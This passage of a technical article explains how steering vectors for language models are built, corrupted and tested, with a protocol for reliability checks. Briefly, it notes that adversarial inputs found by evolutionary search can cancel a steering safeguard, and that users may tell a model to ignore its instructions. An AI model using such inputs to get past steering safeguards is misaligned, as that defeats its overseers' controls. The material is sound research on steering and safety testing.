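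If t is a vector of length 1 in the topic direction, subtracting (v · t)t from v removes the topic component. This raised the score to 0.583, so nearly all the damage came from that one component. The subtraction requires topic labels, whereas the paper's own method uses only the concept labels to choose which variation to remove. That method scored 0.543 on the skewed data, and its vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction.

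*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A vector built by contrasting the model's successes with its failures will largely represent the difference between the answers "entailment" and "contradiction" if most of the failures are in one class. It can then push the model towards one answer without improving its reasoning. Checking the labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because they are all correct. Including equal numbers of each class in both the successes and the failures should avoid this bias.

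### A robust mean

A robust mean limits the influence of bad points on an average. Anderson and colleagues tried replacing the ordinary average on each side of the contrast with a robust mean based on a method from Lee and Valiant (2022), *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. Lee and Valiant designed the method for distributions that naturally produce extreme values, not for corrupted data. Their accuracy guarantee requires billions of samples, though they did not try to optimise its constants, so whether the method is useful for 800 pairs has to be tested experimentally.

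Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, give a simplified version with practical settings. For 800 positive activations, of which the experimenter expects 10% to be bad, it works as follows:

1. Take half the activations, divide them into ten groups of 40, and average each group.
2. Take the median of the ten averages separately for each coordinate. This gives a rough centre.
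3. Measure the distance of all 800 activations from the centre and discard the 80 farthest.
4. Average what remains of the other half, about 360 activations.

The experimenter does the same for the negative activations and subtracts one result from the other. In Lee and Valiant's original formula, the rough centre is also included in the final average, with a weight of about 55% at these settings. Anderson and Phillips got slightly lower errors when they left it out. In the steering paper's brief summary, distant points lose weight instead of being dropped.

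With up to 30% random text in the data, the robust vector steered as well as a vector built from the good pairs alone. With swapped labels, it steered almost as well, except at 40% corruption. It did this by restoring much of the lost length, while its angle stayed about the same as the corrupted vector's. It also removed most of the damage fairly consistently across the three models when the other behaviour pointed in roughly the opposite direction.

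The method failed mainly with closely related behaviours. It relies on bad examples lying farther from the centre than good ones. Swapped examples usually lie farther out because they belong near the other side's average, but power-seeking examples in a wealth-seeking dataset may not, because the two groups overlap. If the wealth-seeking examples are also more spread out, the method discards them and keeps the power-seeking ones. In the test with these two behaviours, the robust vector ended up closer to the power-seeking vector than the plain average was.

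With a larger dataset of 8,068 training pairs, the results varied less between runs, but corruption did similar damage and the robust mean again repaired only part of it.

### Why most other robust estimators failed

Anderson and colleagues also tried several other robust estimators, and most gave almost the same result as the corrupted average. One trims extreme values separately in each coordinate, which is unlikely to catch a shift spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates because each coordinate moves by only 1/64 of the shift's total length.

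Other estimators look for directions in which the data vary suspiciously much, because a cluster of bad points stretches the data towards itself. The usual threshold assumes far more samples than dimensions. Suppose that clean data have a true variance of 1 in every direction. For 10% corruption, the standard filter becomes suspicious when the largest measured variance exceeds about 1.7. But with n samples in d dimensions, chance alone produces a largest variance of about

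(1 + √(d/n))²

This is 4 when n and d are equal, and 10.6 for 800 samples in 4,096 dimensions. The filter therefore classifies clean data as corrupted and keeps discarding good points.

In a simulation with 500 samples, 500 dimensions and 10% corruption, Anderson and Phillips found that two filtering methods did much worse than the plain average. The plain average had an error of 2.5, compared with 13.5 for a standard filter and 20.8 for quantum entropy scoring, which rates each point by its deviation in many directions at once. When they raised the threshold to allow for d/n, the ratio of dimensions to samples, both filters' errors fell to about 1.

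This correction wasn't enough for steering data, where quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the activations are too far from a normal distribution and that having more dimensions than samples makes this worse. The result is surprising because the technique had worked very well on other language-model activations, when Anderson and Phillips estimated the average activation of the word "field" in sentences about farmland after mixing in sentences about fields of study. Quantum entropy scoring almost completely removed the effect of the added sentences in all four models, as long as it stopped after discarding twice the expected share of bad points. The two meanings of "field" are probably easier to separate than the two sides of a steering dataset.

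In the steering experiments, robust averaging usually removed less of the damage when applied to the activation differences than to each side separately, even though pairing removes much of the variation between questions.

### Practical checks

The simplest check is to label a random sample of pairs by hand, without seeing the existing labels, and then compare the two sets of labels. If 10% of the labels in a large dataset are wrong, a random sample of 30 pairs has only about a 4% chance of containing no errors, so thirty correct labels are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 10%. The sample should cover every topic and source, because errors concentrated in one of them can change the vector's direction. The person labelling the sample should also check whether each pair shows the intended behaviour or only a related one.

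The activation differences can help identify which pairs to read for errors. For each pair i, the experimenter computes the average of all the other differences, v₋ᵢ, and checks the sign of dᵢ · v₋ᵢ. A negative value means the pair points against the rest, as a swapped pair typically does. Some correct pairs will also have negative values. For example, about 16% will if their projections onto the vector are normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the mean. Deleting every pair with a negative value would make the remaining pairs look more consistent than the behaviour is, so it's better to delete only those with an identifiable fault.

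Filtering differences by length doesn't replace this check. *SafeSteer* (2025), which builds vectors from harmful and harmless texts, tries keeping only the differences longer than the median, because a short difference may mean the model barely distinguishes the two texts. But swapping a pair's labels doesn't change the length of its difference, and a difference can be long because it is noisy.

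The experimenter can compare the plain and robust mean differences. If they point the same way but the robust one is noticeably longer, random text or swapped labels are likely causes, and retuning the coefficient may be enough. If they point in different directions, the discarded examples may reveal a second behaviour or an unusual topic. Close agreement is less informative, because both averages will reflect a topic that makes up 90% of the data.

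## Testing whether a vector is reliable

A stable vector built from clean data can still steer badly, because the model may not respond to it as intended. Checking for this takes several tests, and the easiest don't require steering the model.

### Before steering: agreement and separation

An experimenter can compute two warning signs from stored activations. Directional agreement, the average cosine similarity introduced earlier, is

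A = (1/n) Σᵢ (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

The separation index d′ measures whether the positive and negative activations form distinct groups along v. The experimenter projects each activation onto v, which gives one number per activation, and computes

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the projected positive and negative activations, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1. With normal distributions, a random positive activation then lies further along v than a random negative one only about 76% of the time.

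Agreement can be high even when d′ is low. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the money question had activations of 12 and 10, and the food question had 5 and 3. Both differences are 2, so agreement is perfect, but d′ is only 0.57 because the topic moves the activations along v more than the behaviour does.

Braun and colleagues compared both measures with steering success on their 36 datasets. Datasets with higher agreement or clearer separation had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. In the six most steerable datasets, most activation differences pointed in a similar direction to v, while in the six least steerable, the differences were scattered and some were perpendicular to v.

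Braun reports that directional agreement had statistically significant rank correlations with steerability and with the share of anti-steerable questions, and that d′ was also a significant predictor. With 36 datasets, a correlation of about 0.33 would be significant at the 5% level, so significance alone doesn't show how well either measure would predict the result for a new behaviour. The evidence also comes from one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and one prompt format.

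Braun computed d′ on the same activations that produced the vector, which can make the separation look better than it is. Suppose that the two sides don't differ at all, and that the activations have variance s² in each of D dimensions. By chance, the averages of n positive and n negative activations will still be about s√(2D/n) apart. The vector points along this gap, so

d′ ≈ √(2D/n)

With 250 activations per side in 4,096 dimensions, noise alone gives a d′ of 5.7, which would look like excellent separation. Real activations vary mainly in far fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller (about 0.7 for 60 equally important directions). All of Braun's datasets were the same size, so the inflation may not have changed the ranking. Someone testing a single vector should still compute it from one half of the pairs and measure both A and d′ on the other half.

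### Held-out questions

In experiments by Braun and colleagues, steering moved the logit difference the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, with shares ranging from 3% to 50% for individual datasets. If the changes in logit difference are roughly normal across questions, the average change is about 1.9 standard deviations when the share is 3%, but only about 0.4 when it is one third. At 50%, the vector is no better on individual questions than a random direction with no average effect.

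Tan and colleagues documented this variation in 2024, using 40 datasets, mostly from Anthropic's collection, and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For corrigibility, the slopes for individual questions formed one broad peak. For other behaviours, including myopic reward, they formed two separate clusters, so an average that falls between the clusters describes hardly any of the questions. In some datasets, one of the clusters was below zero.

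Part of the variation came from the form of the answers. Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters, and "Yes" and "No" where those were the options, before computing their vectors, but the models were still easier to steer towards some answers than others. For corrigibility, steering worked better when the corrigible answer was B, while for self-awareness it worked better when the positive answer was A. Many datasets were easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No".

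Here the response to the vector itself depended on the letter. An ordinary preference for A wouldn't explain this, because a preference that is equal at every coefficient adds a constant offset, which disappears when one subtracts the unsteered logit difference. In the earlier two-dimensional example, an even split of letters made the effects equal, but that example assumed that the model responds to a push in the same way on every question. These results suggest that its response varies between questions.

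The answer's letter or wording explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others, so balanced reporting by letter will catch only some of the failures.

### Changed prompts and new tasks

To test transfer, Tan and colleagues kept the questions and changed the surrounding instructions. In two tests, they built a vector from plain prompts and applied it when the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, they built it under a system prompt that pushed one way and applied it when the user pushed the other way. They compared each transferred vector with one built from the new prompts:

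relative steerability = slope of the transferred vector / slope of the vector built from the new prompts

If the slopes are 0.6 and 0.8, the transferred vector keeps 75% of the effect.

Behaviours that steered well under the original prompts usually did so under the new ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. But the effects were weaker on average under the new prompts, particularly for Qwen. Rank correlation doesn't capture this because it compares only the order of the behaviours, not the size of the effects.

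Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The tendency was weak, with a correlation between the gap in behaviour and relative steerability of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. It is still inconvenient, because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

Hao and colleagues went further and replaced the questions entirely. Their Llama 3 vectors worked on multiple-choice questions like those used to construct them, up to a coefficient of about 2 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 6 for the 70-billion one. The 540 new questions covered nine behaviours. Half offered two opposing choices, and half were open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. A language model rated each reply for the behaviour and for coherence. At best, the behaviour ratings rose slightly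 as the coefficient increased from −2 to +2.

The combined score in this test was the product of the two ratings, which can hide an effect. If the behaviour rating rises from 4 to 5 while coherence falls from 10 to 8, the product stays at 40. Averaging over nine behaviours could also hide one that transferred well. Both the questions and the form of the answers changed, so the test can't show which caused the failure. Moving from letters to prose doesn't always make a vector fail, since the sycophancy vector that Panickssery and colleagues built still worked when they removed only the answer options.

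More recent models may behave differently, but there is little evidence. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) steered free-text output from Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B with vectors built from full written answers. Their test questions came from the same datasets as their training questions, so the results don't show whether such vectors work on new tasks.

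Results may not carry over to larger models either. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, built refusal vectors for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and found that the effect shrank as model size increased. They fitted an exponential curve to the peak effects, but a curve with three adjustable constants can fit almost any three declining points. They describe searching over layers but not over coefficients. Hao and colleagues varied the coefficient and found that the larger Llama 3 model reached the same peak effect as the smaller one but needed a higher coefficient to do so. The larger Llama 2 models may also have needed larger coefficients.

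### Side effects

A vector can also change things it wasn't supposed to. Hao and colleagues tested for this by measuring the perplexity of the unsteered model's replies under the steered model. Perplexity rose for almost every combination of vector and question topic when they steered Llama 3 8B with a coefficient of 1.

Making the model's original replies less likely isn't always harmful. An honesty vector should do this on questions about honesty. If it also does so on unrelated questions, it is changing replies it should leave alone. It therefore helps to report results for relevant and unrelated questions separately.

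Looking at the texts that steering affects most can reveal effects that an average hides. In a preliminary test, Hao and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with an autoencoder feature for French and measured how the likelihood of random texts changed. The likelihood rose most for a French text, as expected, and fell most for a Dutch one, so the feature seems to have pushed the model away from at least one other language.

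Free-form text lost coherence at lower steering coefficients in the smaller Llama 3 model than in the larger one, and at lower coefficients with vectors from a single pair than with averaged ones.

Hao and colleagues also used an evolutionary search to find inputs that cancelled a vector's effect. Such inputs are unlikely to appear in ordinary conversation, but they matter if someone relies on the vector as a safeguard that users may try to defeat.

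### Different vectors with the same effect

When a vector passes all these tests, it is tempting to call it the model's representation of the behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that behaviour alone can't justify this. For a small push, the change in the model's logits is approximately linear:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here o gives the logits, α is the coefficient, and J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each logit changes when one entry of the activation changes slightly. Suppose that there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Then

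J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and the two vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ works equally well, so there are infinitely many such vectors, most of them pointing in a different direction from v.

The proof assumes that the model's response is smooth, that the push is small enough for the linear approximation, and that some nonzero v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 exists. It also implicitly assumes that the same v₀ has no effect on any of the prompts, even though J differs from prompt to prompt. For example, with a two-dimensional activation and a single logit difference, if J is (1, 0) for one prompt, the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) both change the logit difference by 2. If J is (1, 0.2) for another prompt, the same vectors change it by 2 and 3, so they are no longer equivalent.

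A test with 500 multiple-choice questions measures 500 changes in logit difference. When a steering vector v is added at small strength, these changes give 500 linear equations for its 4,096 entries, which leave at least 3,596 dimensions undetermined. A researcher could therefore add many other vectors to v without changing any result in the test. More varied questions narrow the range of possible vectors, but the usual test sets are far too small to determine a single one.

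The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. To estimate how much of the activation space has no effect on the output, the paper measures Llama 3.1 8B's activations on 200 prompts and finds that they vary appreciably in only about 60 directions. But if each prompt contributes one activation, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so most of the 4,096-dimensional space would have shown no variation regardless. Steering along a direction in which activations seldom vary can also change the output. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't shown that the directions with little variation are the same as those with no effect.

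Another experiment added random vectors of length 1, perpendicular to v, and compared trait scores with and without them using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Cohen's d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the paper's 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. But a vector of length 1 may be a small addition if v is much longer, and the equal-length additions described earlier moved the logits at least about half as much as v did.

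The paper then repeated the comparison on the original kind of prompt, new topics and new genres, and concluded that the equivalence persists across all three. Yet Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original prompts, far above the paper's own limit for equivalence. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers. Noise makes an estimate less certain, but it also enlarges the standard deviation in the denominator, which lowers d for a given difference. If each condition had 100 prompts, as in the main test, the standard error would be only about 0.14. These results are hard to reconcile with equivalence, at least for those two traits.

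In all of these comparisons, two vectors that barely change a trait will also get similar scores, so each vector should be compared with no steering as well. This matters most for the two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54, because one would expect them to have rather different effects. Their similar scores could mean that neither did much.

The mean difference v is still a single, well-defined vector for a given population of pairs, but we can't tell from the output which part of it causes the behaviour. A careful report would claim only that adding v changes the behaviour on the tested prompts, not that the model represents the behaviour as v.

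### Vectors that detect a behaviour but push against it

A vector can have the wrong sign. Torop and colleagues studied attention heads, the parallel parts of each attention mechanism, each with its own output vector. For every head, they computed a mean-difference vector for each of corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness. They kept the heads whose vectors detected the concept with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.85 (0.80 for truthfulness), and steered each head separately at more than 40 coefficients.

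Some of these vectors consistently reduced the behaviour when added and increased it when subtracted. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 97% of the time, but the model became steadily less likely to seek wealth as the coefficient rose.

Torop and colleagues call a steering vector inverted if it pushes the wrong way on average, not just on individual anti-steerable examples. Reversing the vector's sign makes it useful.

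Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors in all 15 combinations of model and concept. They selected only the three strongest for each combination, 45 in total, so the experiment doesn't measure what share of heads have such vectors. Their result also doesn't contradict the link Braun found between separation and steering. Braun compared datasets at one residual-stream layer, chosen in earlier work because steering works there, while Torop and colleagues searched many individual heads for exceptions.

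Their proposed check looks at how later heads respond:

1. Add the vector at one head with coefficient α, and run the model on a set of questions without generating any answers.
2. For each later head that detects the behaviour well, measure the average change along that head's own vector, and divide it by the normal standard deviation along that vector.
3. Repeat this for several values of α and fit a line. The slope shows whether the later head registers more or less of the behaviour as α rises.
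4. Average the slopes over the later heads. If the result is negative, reverse the sign of the original vector.

For corrigibility in Gemma, this test took about three seconds per coefficient, compared with nearly three minutes to generate steered replies. It correctly classified 81% of a sample of 45 inverted and 45 normal vectors. Its accuracy on ordinary heads could well be lower, because the sample was balanced and contained only vectors with clear effects.

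A more practical test used Inference-Time Intervention, which steers many attention heads at once. Reversing the steering direction for heads with negative scores improved the result in 27 of 30 experiments, and the three exceptions were all in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, the unsteered score was 0.71 out of 1. The standard method left it at 0.71 when steering was meant to raise it, and raised it to 0.75 when steering was meant to lower it. With the corrected signs, the scores were 0.82 and 0.65, respectively.

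Torop and colleagues tested only vectors for attention heads. For a single vector in the residual stream, trying both signs on validation questions is easy and gives more direct evidence than any measurement on later heads.

### Poor data or no single direction

When a vector fails even with the right sign, the dataset may be flawed, or the behaviour may not correspond to a single direction. Tan and colleagues consider both possibilities. They found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both of their models, with a rank correlation of 0.769, and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But they had only one dataset per behaviour, so either badly written datasets or behaviours that are hard to steer in any model would produce this correlation. Distinguishing between these explanations would require at least two independently written datasets per behaviour.

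There is good evidence that a vector can fail because of its data or the method used to estimate it. In the experiment with skewed topics described earlier, the steering score nearly halved when most examples came from one topic, even though the concepts stayed the same. Wu and colleagues' trained vectors also clearly outperformed the mean difference on the same *AxBench* concepts, so many of those concepts had a single useful direction that averaging did not recover. Most of these concepts were concrete topics, however, so the result may not extend to broad attitudes such as corrigibility.

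Braun concludes instead that adding a constant vector is too simple for many behaviours. The difficult datasets stayed difficult in all seven prompt formats, and their activation differences did not point in a consistent direction. The two clusters that Tan and colleagues found for myopic reward are also consistent with this explanation.

Low agreement may mean that a behaviour has several directions, but it can also occur when noisy differences scatter widely around one true direction. For broad attitudes, the evidence so far can't distinguish between these explanations, and both probably contribute. The seven formats also used the same underlying questions, so a fault in those questions would have affected all of them.

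An experimenter can investigate a particular case by sorting the activation differences into two clusters by direction, computing a vector from each, and testing both vectors on held-out questions from both clusters. If each vector works only on its own cluster, one direction isn't enough. If neither works on either cluster, the pairs are worth rechecking. The experimenter can also train a vector by gradient descent. If it steers the model on held-out questions of every kind, a suitable direction exists, and the problem is in the data or the averaging.

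### A test protocol

Before starting the following procedure, the experimenter sets aside validation questions for choosing settings and test questions for the final result. Every comparison should use the same questions.

| Condition | How to build it | What a similar result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Set the coefficient to zero | The vector has no effect |
| Random vectors | Draw 19 random directions and rescale them to the length of v | Any push of this size has the same effect |
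| Scrambled pairs | Swap the two sides of a random half of the pairs, average, and rescale to the length of v | The effect comes from variation in the dataset rather than the behaviour |
| Single pairs | Compute one vector from each of 20 randomly chosen training pairs | Averaging wasn't necessary |
| Prompting | Write an instruction that asks for the behaviour | The vector offers no more control than an instruction |

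Nineteen is a convenient number of random vectors because, if v were no different from them, it would beat them all only one time in twenty. Random vectors are fairly easy to beat, since activations vary much more in some directions than in others and a random vector mostly misses the directions with the most variation. A scrambled vector contains the same kind of variation as the real data, but the behaviour largely cancels out. Repeating the scrambling several times is also worthwhile.

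The single pairs should come from the same dataset as v. Hao and colleagues included a single-pair baseline, but it contrasted two written descriptions, such as maximising control over decisions and deferring to humans, while their larger datasets consisted of answered multiple-choice questions. The single pair's poor result could therefore be due to its format as much as its size. Reporting all 20 results also shows how much they vary with the choice of pair.

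The tests then go from cheap to expensive:

1. Compute the vector from half the training pairs, and measure directional agreement and d′ on the other half. Very low values are a reason to inspect the pairs before going further.
2. Choose the sign and coefficient on the validation questions. Give the single pairs their own coefficients, and let the prompt have several wordings. The random and scrambled vectors should get the same coefficient as v, so that the pushes are equally long.
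3. Run all conditions on the held-out multiple-choice questions. Report the average change in logit difference and the share of anti-steerable questions, separately for each answer letter.
4. Repeat this with different system prompts and user instructions, including ones that discourage the behaviour, and on a task that didn't contribute to the vector.
5. Generate free text for all conditions. A judge that doesn't know which condition produced a reply should rate the behaviour, relevance and fluency separately.
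6. Measure general knowledge and reasoning at the coefficient chosen for use, along with the perplexity of unsteered replies on unrelated questions.

If one third of 500 held-out questions are anti-steerable, the standard error of that share is about 2 percentage points. With 50 questions it is nearly 7 points, which is too large to tell a share of 30% from one of 40%.

The coefficient needs an upper limit, because the search may otherwise pick a value that damages the text. Torop and colleagues stopped increasing it once more than 5% of free-text replies had degraded. They gave any degraded reply the lowest behaviour score when trying to increase the behaviour and the highest when trying to reduce it, so that it couldn't count as a success. In multiple-choice tests, they also rejected coefficients at which the model chose the same option more than 80% of the time.

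Prompting is worth a serious attempt because it beat most steering methods in the benchmarks described earlier. It is also worth testing the prompt and the vector together, and testing both when users ask the model to ignore its instructions.

For the capability test, counting the questions that change in each direction is more sensitive than comparing the total numbers of correct answers with and without steering. Suppose a model answers 1,000 of 2,000 questions correctly without steering, and steering turns 50 of those right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right. The net loss is 20 questions, or 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.45 points. Treating the two totals as independent samples would give a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the same loss would look like chance.
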